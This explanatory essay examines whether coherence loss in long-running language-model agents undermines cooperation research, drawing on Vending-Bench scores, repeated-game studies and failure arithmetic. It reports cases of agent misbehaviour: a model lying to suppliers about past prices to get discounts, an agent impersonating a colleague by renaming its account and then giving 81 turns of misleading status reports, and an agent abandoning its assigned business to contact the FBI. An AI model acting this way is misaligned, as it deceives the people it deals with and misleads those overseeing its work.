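# Whether the coherence limits of language-model agents are a passing obstacle for cooperation research

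## The problem of long runs in cooperation experiments

Cooperation research with language models studies how AI systems behave toward one another when each could gain at the others' expense. Researchers place several systems in a simulated world, let them share a resource, trade or vote on rules, and record whether they keep agreements, punish cheats or use up the shared resource. Much of the behavior that interests researchers appears only after many rounds, by which point the systems may have lost track of where they are and what they were doing. A group that stops cooperating late in an experiment may therefore be selfish or confused, and researchers often cannot tell which from its moves alone.

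### Agents and sandboxes

A language model is a program that continues a text. It keeps no memory between calls, so it can use only the text it receives and what it learned in training. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. In the simplest version, which Backlund and Petersson describe in *Vending-Bench* (2025), the model repeatedly chooses actions based on its objective and what happened in earlier passes. The scaffold is everything around the model, such as memory stores, notes, summaries and reminders. A sandbox is a simulated world with fixed rules in which researchers observe how agents behave. One example is GovSim, where most groups of agents fail to preserve a renewable resource, according to the summary in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

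In these experiments, a turn is one response by one agent, a round is one step of the game for all agents, and a run is one play of the game from start to finish. On each turn, the scaffold assembles a prompt from the rules, the current state of the world and whatever history it has kept. The model returns a move, and the sandbox applies all the agents' moves and computes the new state.

A lab might plan a shared-resource game with ten agents and 200 rounds. Each agent takes one turn per round, in which it draws units from a common stock and may put some back, so a run has 2,000 turns. If each turn adds 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the record, the full record reaches 300,000 tokens. An agent that rereads the whole record every round reads about 30 million tokens over the run, and all ten together read about 300 million. The lab will probably give its agents a shortened history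 instead. The agents then lose any information that this history omits or garbles, unless the sandbox supplies it again.

### Why cooperation takes many rounds

In a single round of a game like the lab's, a player gains by taking too much and faces no later consequences. Repetition can change this, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and one player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. The other player can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ) from always cooperating and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) from defecting from the start, so cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more. The folk theorem generalizes this result to show that sustained cooperation can be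 stable among players who care enough about later rounds. The argument fails if everyone knows in advance which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect. This makes the threat of punishment empty in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first.

Reputation and retaliation depend on past interactions, and experiments with language models have mostly been too short for their effects to show. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Memory Curse* that earlier repeated-game studies usually lasted no more than 10 rounds. They ran four such games for up to 500 rounds and told the agents that another round would follow with a probability of, for example, 99%. They also varied how many past rounds the agents could see. When agents could see none, cooperation was near zero in two of the games, one about paying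 into a common pot and one about trusting a partner. When they could see two, it rose sharply for most models.

Some groups also start slowly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which an agent loses nothing by helping others, in runs of 10, 20 or 30 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 15.2 tasks on average at one run length and 80.0 at a longer one, far more than the extra rounds alone would explain, and it needed fewer than half as many messages per task in the longer runs. Researchers who used only short runs would have mistaken its early confusion for its normal behavior.

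Depletion is slower still. Suppose the stock in the lab's game starts at 1,000 units and grows by 5% each round. The ten agents can then take 50 units a round between them indefinitely, or five each, net of what they put back. If every agent takes six, the stock still holds about 874 units after round 10 but runs out in round 37. If only two of the ten take six, about 975 units remain after round 10 and the stock runs out in round 67. A 10-round study would miss both collapses. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) offers similar evidence from a comparison with humans. Groups of language-model agents exhausted a shared supply of apples before 250 time steps, while human groups sustained theirs for 1,000 steps with slower regrowth. Only humans played the longer version, because the agents' supply had already collapsed, so the study doesn't compare the two groups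 under the same conditions at that length.

### Losing track, retaliating and drifting

Suppose two agents stop putting units back in round 120 of the lab's game, when the stock is 400. One stops because a summary some rounds earlier garbled its notes, which now give the stock as 900, a level at which there is little reason to restock. The other has the right figure and stops because three of its neighbors stopped in round 118, but the two agents look the same in the log of moves.

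The agent with the wrong figure shows coherence loss, which is a decline in coherence during a run. Coherence is an agent's ability to keep an accurate picture of its situation and act consistently on its goals throughout a long run. "Picture" here means only what the agent states and acts on, and implies nothing about inner experience. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, instead defines coherence as consistency with a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan. Accuracy matters because an agent that restocks sensibly for a pool of 900 could meet the survey's definition while the real pool empties.

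An agent that retaliates because it has read events correctly is still coherent. Its change of strategy is evidence about its disposition, meaning how it tends to treat others when it understands its situation. Researchers who study cooperation usually want to measure disposition. Coherence loss contaminates that measurement and can make an agent look either less or more cooperative than it is. For example, an agent that has forgotten a betrayal may look forgiving.

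A derailment is worse than a slip because the agent goes on acting on a false or irrelevant picture of its situation and seldom recovers. One of Backlund and Petersson's agents derailed when it assumed its orders had been delivered before they arrived. If the next round's report corrects the false 900, the agent has only slipped. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of long-running agents, uses "meltdown" for a shift from coherent but incorrect behavior to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. Meltdowns are easy to spot in a log, but an agent that misreads the stock for 80 rounds while otherwise behaving normally is much harder to find and may do as much damage.

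One slip can end a game. If the lab's ten agents once mistake the whole stock for the amount they may share out, and take it all in that round, nothing is left to grow back. If every turn carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error, only about 14% of runs as long as the lab's, at 2,000 turns, would contain none. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Theory of Scene*, though, that agents behave alike even when different models drive them, so errors probably bunch together. More runs would then have no serious errors, but in the others several agents would go wrong in the same round.

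Behavioral drift is the broadest of these terms and covers any gradual change in an agent's conduct over a run, whatever the cause. Growing distrust, a new trading habit and a slowly decaying memory all count. Writers often treat drift as if it were always harmful. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines it as progressive degradation but also includes the emergence of new, unintended strategies, such as when a compliance agent starts storing interim results in its chat history instead of its memory tool. That agent may still understand its situation perfectly well. Rath's figures, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, are projections from a simulation, not measurements of running agents, so a lab can't use them to plan for a particular rate of drift.

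The moves alone are not enough to tell the causes apart. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) usefully treats play as a chain from observation to belief to action. In the agent with the wrong stock, the link from observation to belief is broken. In the retaliating agent, both links hold. An agent could also state the stock correctly and then act as if it didn't know it. A researcher who only asked the agents for the figure and checked their answers would miss this.

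Liu and colleagues supply the best evidence that cooperation can also decay with no sign of derailment. In 18 of their 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the agents saw more history. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. Cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers kept the prompts equally long but replaced the real history with invented cooperative records, so the content of the history, and not its length alone, drove much of the decline. It is less clear whether the decline is strategic. Liu and colleagues suspect that a history full of defections also pulls the model toward continuing the pattern, which is hardly a strategic choice. But the decline often shrank when they stopped the models from reasoning step by step, which suggests that deliberation contributes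 to it. All seven models were open, with at most 120 billion parameters, and larger systems may behave differently.

### From two days to several weeks

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which made long-running groups of agents popular, predates most of these distinctions. The experiment ran 25 GPT-3.5 agents in a small simulated town for two game days, which took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars. Each agent had a memory stream, a running list of everything it had experienced, from which the scaffold picked entries by recency, importance and relevance. The agents also wrote periodic reflections and daily plans. The plans helped keep their behavior consistent over time. When the prompt gave only his background and the time of day, one student would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one.

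Social effects appeared within two days. One agent began with the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and by the end 13 of the 25 agents knew about it and five of the 12 she had invited came. This also hints at how long a norm might take to establish, since a rule against overdrawing a common stock would have to spread through the same sort of conversation and then survive some violations.

Park and colleagues reported three kinds of erratic behavior, and only the first is clearly a matter of coherence. As memories piled up, agents found it harder to retrieve the relevant ones and to choose a suitable place for what they were doing, so some began having lunch in a bar meant for the evening. Second, some agents walked into an occupied one-person bathroom or entered shops after closing time. These agents had probably never had the rule in usable form, so they could not have lost track of it, and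 Park and colleagues thought a clearer description of the place would fix the problem. Third, agents were too polite and cooperative, which Park and colleagues attributed to instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. The party's host rarely refused a suggestion, however little it suited her, and over time the interests of others reshaped her own. Her behavior drifted because of a disposition she had from the start. This may be the most awkward of the three findings for cooperation research, because agents that cannot say no will look very cooperative.

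Park and colleagues called their timescale relatively short and asked for longer observation. Others have since run longer experiments. In *Emergence World*, for example, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran groups of ten agents continuously for 15 days.

### Three ways to respond

The lab now has to decide what to do about coherence loss in its 2,000 turns. Careful work on the problem may be out of date by the time it is published if the loss is a passing defect of current models. But if some of it persists, a lab that ignores it will keep mistaking the agents' confusion for selfishness or generosity.

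Cooperation research can wait to run long games until models stay coherent for that many turns. The strongest reason to wait is a trend reported by Chen and colleagues. They find that the length of tasks leading models complete at a fixed reliability, measured by how long a human would take, has grown roughly exponentially over recent model generations. They treat this as a measurement, not a law, because comparisons across model generations remain contested.

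The lab can also work around the limits by shortening its runs or by correcting what the agents believe about their situation, for instance by including the true stock in every prompt. Chen and colleagues find that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can complete more than the model does, and the lab already controls the scaffold. Shorter runs may also lose little for some questions, since changing the number of rounds in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* mostly left the ranking of models unchanged.

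Cooperation research can instead study the breakdown itself, as a risk of systems already in use. Akkil and colleagues point to customer-service fleets and infrastructure agents that run continuously, often alongside other companies' agents, where small biases can compound over weeks in ways an hour-long test will not catch. People who depend on a shared resource lose it whether the agents that deplete it are greedy or confused.

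## Measuring whether agents stay coherent for longer

Waiting makes sense for the lab only if newer models stay coherent for longer. The best-documented evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company Petersson co-founded, which has tested successive models on a simulated vending-machine business since early 2025. Scores have risen a great deal, but they measure money, and an agent can earn more for reasons that have little to do with keeping track of its situation.

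### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing models requires the same environment and scaffold. If the lab tested last year's model with a plain chat history and this year's with a notebook and reminders, it couldn't tell whether the new model or the new scaffold had improved the result. Settings that look minor can matter too. A model that reasons at length before each move fills its context window (the text it can take in at once) sooner, so the scaffold has to shorten its history more often.

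Each model also needs several runs, because the same agent can do very well once and fail early the next time. Andon Labs usually uses five, which is too few to tell us much about rare failures. A model that derails in one run out of five on average will get through five runs without derailing about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At the usual 95% confidence level, a model with five clean runs could still derail in as many as 45% of runs, and the lab would need 59 clean runs to lower that limit to 5%. Even a 5% rate is high for a group, because if each of the lab's ten agents independently had a 5% chance of derailing, about 40% of its games would contain at least one derailed agent.

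Researchers should report the worst run and the spread alongside the mean. If model A ends all five runs with $5,000, while model B ends four with $6,200 and one with $200, both average $5,000. But something went badly wrong in one of B's runs, and the lab needs to know about it. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five balances) shows the difference, at $5,000 for A and about $3,100 for B.

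### Vending-Bench in early 2025

In the original Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers through a search tool, orders by email, sets prices and sends a subordinate agent to restock the machine. Each step is simple, but doing them in the right order over months of simulated time is hard. A run takes up to 2,000 messages and more than 20 million tokens. Most of those tokens are repeats, because the model rereads up to 30,000 tokens of history each time it acts.

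Backlund and Petersson scored runs by net worth, which counts unsold stock as well as cash, and also recorded how many days passed before sales stopped. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a mean net worth of $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for a human who played once. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that derailed. The human thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, though one human run is too few to test that or to compare the reliability of people and models.

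The date on which an agent's sales stop measures its coherence better than its net worth does. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human did but charged too little for them, so its net worth grew less. An agent can price badly while still understanding its situation. GPT-4o mini also stopped operating around day 100, which looks much more like a loss of coherence.

Sonnet's worst run began with the mistake mentioned earlier, in which an agent assumes too soon that its orders have arrived. A supplier's email had given an expected delivery date, and on that date the agent told its subordinate to restock the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, and the restocking failed. The agent concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed, which the simulation did not allow. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, the agent treated it as theft and wrote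 to the FBI about an automated cybercrime. Whenever the scaffold sent its standard reminder to continue, the agent answered that there was no business left to run, and its last message was empty.

OpenAI's o3-mini made the same mistake at the start of its worst run and went looking for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it stopped calling its tools in the required format and wrote sentences about using them instead. It repeatedly announced that it was moving to the next day, but the day never changed. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. By then, knowing what was in stock would not have helped, because its messages had no effect on the simulation.

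A person could have recovered from either mistake by waiting a few hours or checking the storage again. The agents seldom recovered, but in one run an agent using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It declared the business a failure around message 245 and produced little of use for hundreds of messages, some of which told a story about itself in the third person. Around message 1,081, it noticed the date on an old email, worked out that the goods had arrived and began selling again. Studies of derailment should therefore record when an agent breaks down and whether and when it recovers.

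Running out of memory does not seem to explain why the agents stopped selling. Backlund and Petersson compared the day the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days on average after its memory was full, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse than agents with smaller ones.

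The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only nine averages, one of which is an outlier. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns, because an agent that uses few messages per simulated day will tend to both fill its memory and break down later. The individual cases are more informative. Haiku broke down before its memory was full, and Sonnet kept going for weeks after its memory filled, so a full memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for a breakdown. It may still contribute to one, because the agent then has to drop old messages.

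### Vending-Bench 2 and its scores

Andon Labs replaced the benchmark with *Vending-Bench 2* in November 2025. In the new version, suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or try to substitute different goods, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. A run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but ends early if the agent goes bankrupt by failing to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, excluding unsold stock, and the agent's instructions include this rule. The scaffold also has better tools for notes and reminders.

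Because of these changes, scores from the two versions cannot be compared directly. The second version is harder, runs for longer, uses a different scaffold and counts different things, so GPT-5.1's lower score there ($1,473, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $2,218 in the first version) does not show that models got worse during 2025.

In a 2026 talk, Petersson said that a run of the vending simulation takes about 2,000 turns, while the other tests on his chart take 175 or fewer, though he added that he had not surveyed every benchmark. A leading model's record over a simulated year of vending therefore covers many more consecutive decisions than the 200 that each of the lab's agents has to make.

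The table gives mean final balances by the month in which each score was public. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, but Andon Labs ran GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 six times each for the update that added them, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Score public | Mean final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | $1,473 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
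| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by May 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | by August 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $5,422 |

The best mean result nearly tripled in ten months, but it is still only a quarter of the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn in the simulation. Nobody has earned that amount in an actual run, unlike the $844 a human earned in the first version of the benchmark.

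Some of the gaps between neighbors in the table mean little. The means for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by only $245, while the leaderboard lists ± figures of $2,094 and $1,181 for them, respectively, so five runs each are too few to tell which model is better. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is more than $4,300, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The leaderboard does not list the worst run, but a reader can calculate a lower bound for it. The lowest of n values can lie at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations below the mean. For five runs that is about 1.8 standard deviations, or exactly four standard errors (the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5). If the ± is a standard error, which is the less favorable of the two usual readings, none of Opus 5's five runs can have ended below about $2,800, and none of Astra's below about $11,200. The same calculation gives a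 lower bound of at least $2,100 for every model in the top ten, more than four times the starting balance. In early 2025, all models had runs in which they went bankrupt.

This is the best sign in the data that early derailments of the FBI kind have become rare among leading models, but it is limited in two ways. The top ten models were chosen for having the highest means among 63, and a model with one or two ruined runs would probably have dropped out of that group. Late derailments are also hard to detect from the final balance. An agent that earns $40 a day and stops working on day 300 still ends the year with about $12,400, against $15,100 if it had carried on, and that balance would look like the result of an ordinary weak run. To catch such cases, a researcher would have to read the logs or track daily sales.

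More runs would tighten the estimate but raise the cost. By Andon Labs' figures, one simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. Putting an upper bound of 5% on the derailment rate would take 59 runs without a derailment, which would cost about $6,100 with Sol and $48,000 with Astra.

Andon Labs also fits a straight line through the models that set a new record when they came out. The line rises by $822 a month and fits closely (R² = 0.95), partly because newer models that did worse are left out. It describes the best available model at each date, so it does not predict how the next model from a given company will do.

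### How money mixes coherence with other abilities

Every balance in the table partly reflects business skill. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports, based on Andon Labs' documentation, that GPT-5.1 ended with a low balance partly because it trusted its suppliers too much. The model paid a supplier that had already gone out of business and bought soda at $2.40 a can. An agent can make both mistakes even if it remembers its orders and cash perfectly.

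Andon Labs saw no sign of decline during Gemini 3 Pro's runs in November 2025, and it now says the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year. If the best model had already stopped declining within runs when its balance was $5,478, that change can't explain most of the later climb to $15,515. Andon Labs also finds that its top models get good prices by bargaining persistently or choosing better suppliers, which is a likelier cause. Steady tool use is a coarse measure of coherence, since an agent can keep calling tools regularly while wrong about its stock. Even so, the lab shouldn't take a tripled balance to mean that agents stay coherent three times as long.

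An agent's willingness to deceive can also raise its balance, and that reflects disposition rather than coherence. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about 21% lower than it had really paid. In another, it claimed to be paying a discounted price that its supplier had refused to give it, and the new supplier matched that price. But a high score doesn't require deception. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra, which leads the table, never lied.

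Andon Labs had to separate lies from errors, much as the lab did with the agent whose notes gave the wrong stock. It counts a false price in an email as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. It explains that models "misremember prices all the time". That remark dates from September 2026 and covers models near the top of the table, so agents that run a business successfully for a year still make small memory errors.

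The lab can measure coherence in its own game more directly than a bank balance does. In every round, it can ask each agent for the current stock and the agent's own last move, and store the answers beside the true values. For each model, it can then report the share of runs without a derailment, the round in which each derailment began, and whether the agent recovered. It would also have to check that the agents' moves are consistent with the figures they state.

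### When a newer model scores lower

Progress has been quick in some model families and uneven in others. Andon Labs reports results of $35 for Grok 4.3, $3,887 for Grok 4.5, $9,047 for Grok 4.6 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. Results for Anthropic's Opus models rose from version 4.6 to 4.7, fell sharply with 4.8, recovered with 5 and fell again, by about $1,900, with 5.5. That last drop is no larger than the ± figure for Opus 5 and may be partly due to chance.

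Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model as much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models, with failures the company had seen in far weaker ones. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high and often left the vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization. Petersson reported that Fable 5, another Anthropic model, also scored below Opus 4.7, and that the team first suspected a fault in its benchmark.

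Opus 4.8's result has two explanations, with different implications for coherence. Petersson pointed to Anthropic's documentation of the model, which he said described removing a part of its training meant to develop business skills. On this view, the model became a worse trader, and we can't infer anything about long runs in general from its score.

The other explanation is Andon Labs' hypothesis that the agent forgot more at the highest reasoning setting because its history was condensed more often. When Andon Labs reran the model at a lower setting, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The highest setting used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which led to more than twice as many compactions, the points at which the scaffold condenses the history to make room. The overlapping notes fit this explanation, while the acceptance of high prices fits the first one better.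 Nobody has isolated either cause, and both may have played a part.

If the second explanation is even partly right, the model lost more of its memory because it wrote more to itself, even though the environment and scaffold stayed fixed. A lab that compares two models at their highest reasoning settings may therefore be comparing how often the scaffold cut their history. Running each model at two reasoning settings and counting the compactions in every run would show whether this is happening. The result also limits what the 2025 finding about full memories can support. Backlund and Petersson showed that growing input was not the sole cause of breakdowns in models that are now far behind the leaders, which does not rule out harm from lost history in later models.

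The lab should therefore test the specific model and setting it plans to use, and should not assume that the newest version of a family is the most coherent. In May 2026, a lab that upgraded from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have switched to a model that did worse on the best available long-run test.

### Checking the trend outside vending

The scores in the table come from one company and one kind of business. Training aimed at business tasks could raise them without making agents more coherent elsewhere, and the case of Opus 4.8 suggests that such training can have a large effect. *MerchantBench* (2026), published in July, is an independent test designed explicitly to measure long-term coherence. An agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days, in an environment that handles individual orders and draws on 98,843 real product records.

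MerchantBench can check the trend only if someone runs successive models on it, because scores from a single month show only a ranking. The lab would need to run older models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same shop and with the same scaffold as the models of late 2026. If the order of models and the share of ruined runs changed as they did in vending, the improvement would look general. If the newer models pulled ahead only in vending, their gains would more likely come from skills specific to the vending benchmark.

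Even if the two tests agreed, higher balances would not necessarily show that agents stay coherent for longer. *AutoVend* (2026) reports in its survey of related work that benchmarks in which an agent acts as the seller, including MerchantBench, mainly judge it by its accumulated economic outcome. An agent could do better on both tests by bargaining or setting prices well, without keeping better track of its stock, so the lab would want to know when and how often agents derailed in each test, as well as their balances.

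How a benchmark simulates its world also affects the spread between runs. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that a language model writes the suppliers' emails in Vending-Bench, so the same agent can meet different suppliers and have different luck from one run to the next. A wide spread there may come from the world as much as from the agent. *YC-Bench* (2026), which simulates one year of a startup over hundreds of turns, removes this source of variation by using fixed rules and scripted clients. Differences between runs of the same scenario then come from the agent's own choices. The simulation is less realistic, though, because scripted clients can't mislead an agent in new ways.

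For cooperation research, *CoffeeBench* (2026) is closer to the lab's situation. It puts farmers, roasters and retailers into one economy as separate agents, each trying to maximize its own income. Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench, also has several competing agents, but they all run the same kind of business. When one firm in a supply chain derails, others are left with missing deliveries or unpaid bills. A trend measured on single agents may therefore understate how often a group gets into trouble, and the lab would have to count derailments per game as well as per agent.

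## Judging whether more capable models will remove the remaining failures

Leading models derail less often in vending tasks than they did in early 2025. Whether the lab's own games will also stop going wrong as models improve depends on how long the games last, how many agents play, and whether an agent that loses track recovers. The rates in the arithmetic below are illustrative, since the lab has not yet measured how often agents derail in its game.

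### Fewer derailments, longer games

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of derailing on each turn, independently. Its chance of finishing 200 turns without derailing is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. The chance that all ten agents finish is 13.5%, the same as the earlier estimate for 2,000 turns. If a more capable model cut the per-turn chance to 0.01%, these figures would rise to 98% and 82%.

A lab with such a model would probably use it for longer games, since norms and slow depletion need many rounds. If runs grow tenfold, to 2,000 rounds, each agent's chance of never derailing is back at 82% and the group's at 13.5%, which cancels the gain. For small rates, the chance that nobody derails is roughly e^(−dNT), where d is the derailing rate per turn, N the number of agents and T the number of rounds. Increasing the number of agents therefore lowers this chance as much as increasing the number of rounds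 by the same factor, so 100 agents over 200 rounds do as badly as ten agents over 2,000.

If the game keeps its length, better models do help. For 95% of the lab's 2,000-turn games to finish without a derailment, d has to be about 0.0026%, or one turn in 39,000. Confirming a rate that low would again take 59 clean runs, or 118,000 turns, and even lower rates would take more turns to confirm.

### Agents that recover

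These figures are calculated as if every derailment were permanent, but agents do sometimes recover, as one did in Vending-Bench after hundreds of wasted messages. Suppose a derailed agent has a probability r of recovering on each turn, and let c be the share of turns on which an agent is coherent. In the long run, derailments and recoveries are equally frequent, so c × d = (1 − c) × r, which gives c = r/(r + d).

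If a coherent agent has a 0.1% chance of derailing on each turn (d) and a derailed agent has a 1% chance of recovering (r), an agent is coherent on 91% of turns in the long run, and each derailment lasts 100 turns on average. All ten agents are coherent at the same time in only 39% of rounds. If r is also 0.1%, each agent is coherent on only 50% of turns.

Long-run coherence here depends only on the ratio of r to d, so a model that derails a tenth as often but takes ten times as long to recover is no more coherent in the long run. That combination is plausible because when a capable agent acts sensibly on a false figure, it and its neighbors have little reason to suspect an error.

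Slow recovery takes a long time to show its full effect. An agent that starts out coherent is coherent at turn t with probability c + (1 − c)(1 − r − d)^t. With r and d both at 0.1%, this probability is still 84% at turn 200, far above the 50% it eventually approaches. A 200-round test would therefore reveal a lot about d and very little about r, although r matters just as much in games of several thousand rounds.

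The damage a derailed agent causes may also remain after it recovers, as in GovSim, where a collapsed resource never returns. If a derailed agent has a 1% chance on each turn of doing something irreversible and a 1% chance of recovering, half of all derailments end in permanent damage. If the chance of recovering were 10%, only one in 11 would.

### What researchers know about recovery

Agents recover poorly when nothing forces them to notice a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged some deviation in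 31% of the runs, but no response removed the false state.

These figures overstate how rarely agents recover. Runs in which the agents corrected themselves probably succeeded, so they would not be among the 95. A language model did the annotation, although its results agreed fairly well with human labels of the decisive mistake. It placed the original error earlier than the human label in 37 of 88 runs, which makes sense because it was looking for the first error that led to the failure.

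Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report was reasonable on the assumption that the question had reached Turner, and nothing in the run made the agent check that assumption.

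Agents recover much more often when a check alerts them to a failure. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents fixed 87.9% of failed goals within the next seven checks when the workload was small, and 73.0% when it was about sixteen times larger. All five models recovered less often at the larger size, with drops ranging from 8.4 percentage points for the Grok model to 22.0 for the GPT model. The formula r/(r + d) assumes a constant r, so its result will be too high if recovery also gets harder as the lab's games grow.

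*ASIWorld* (2026), a survival sandbox, found a similar difference. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but they kept losing details when no error message prompted them. The lab's agent with a stock of 900 in its notes gets no error message about the wrong note, so its chance of recovering depends largely on whether the sandbox reports the true stock.

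### Where independence fails

The assumption that turns fail independently is often wrong. In its textbook form, each step fails with probability ε, so a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Chen and colleagues regard this as a useful null model to compare real runs with, not as a confirmed law. Coding agents, for example, depart from it because they show signs of trouble before they fail, and their failures cluster at one stage of the work.

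Chen and colleagues also count Vending-Bench as evidence against the simple model, because most runs there went well and a few failed, instead of all runs getting gradually worse. This is weaker evidence than the signs of strain. If derailments are permanent, the simple model also predicts that each run either goes well or fails, and that a smooth decline appears only in the average over many runs.

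Assuming that errors are independent can greatly overestimate how often agents fail. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents work through chains of dependent requests to software services. GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time, so it would finish about 35% of 20-segment chains if its errors were independent. It finished 72.7%. The gap probably has two causes. The grading misses some mistakes because it mainly checks the last segment and the earlier results that segment depends on. Also, a model that handles the early segments in an environment tends to handle the later ones.

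Ord (2025) made a similar assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, which would give each agent a half-life. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate falls as the task continues. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, it therefore does better on longer tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on shorter ones.

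A standard curve from survival analysis describes a changing failure rate with one extra parameter, k. The chance of lasting t turns is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is lower. If the lab's agent has a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 turns and its failure rate is constant, it has an 87% chance of lasting 200 turns and a 3% chance of lasting 5,000. With k = 0.6, those chances are 77% and 16%. In that case, a lab that knew only the 1,000-turn figure and assumed a constant rate would overestimate its agent's chance of lasting through short games.

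Ord studied research-engineering tasks and measured their length in human time, so his results do not give a failure rate per turn for the lab. A falling rate may also reflect sorting, in which agents badly suited to a task fail early and leave those that were suited to it from the start. In the lab's game, the rate could even rise over a run, as the history grows and the scaffold repeatedly condenses it.

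Errors probably also cluster across agents, which leaves more games clean. If the lab's ten agents always derailed in the same games, the share of clean games would be 82% instead of 13.5%. For agents that run on the same model, the share is probably somewhere in between. One agent may also pass its false beliefs on to others. This makes the first derailment more damaging, but it doesn't make clean games rarer, because a game is no longer clean once one agent has derailed.

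### A study of how models fail

The arithmetic so far concerns how often agents fail, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines what the failures look like. A model that does something other than what people intend may consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it may behave erratically and pursue no goal. The study did not measure whether smarter models lose track of their situation more often, though readers can easily misread the results that way.

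It splits a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers to the same question scatter around their average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance (Variance/Error). It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

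Error incoherence can rise as models improve. Suppose an older model has a bias² of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04, so its total error is 0.20 and its error incoherence is 0.2. A newer model has a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03, so its total error is 0.05 and its error incoherence is 0.6. The newer model has a quarter of the total error and lower variance, but its error incoherence is three times as high because bias² fell proportionally more than variance.

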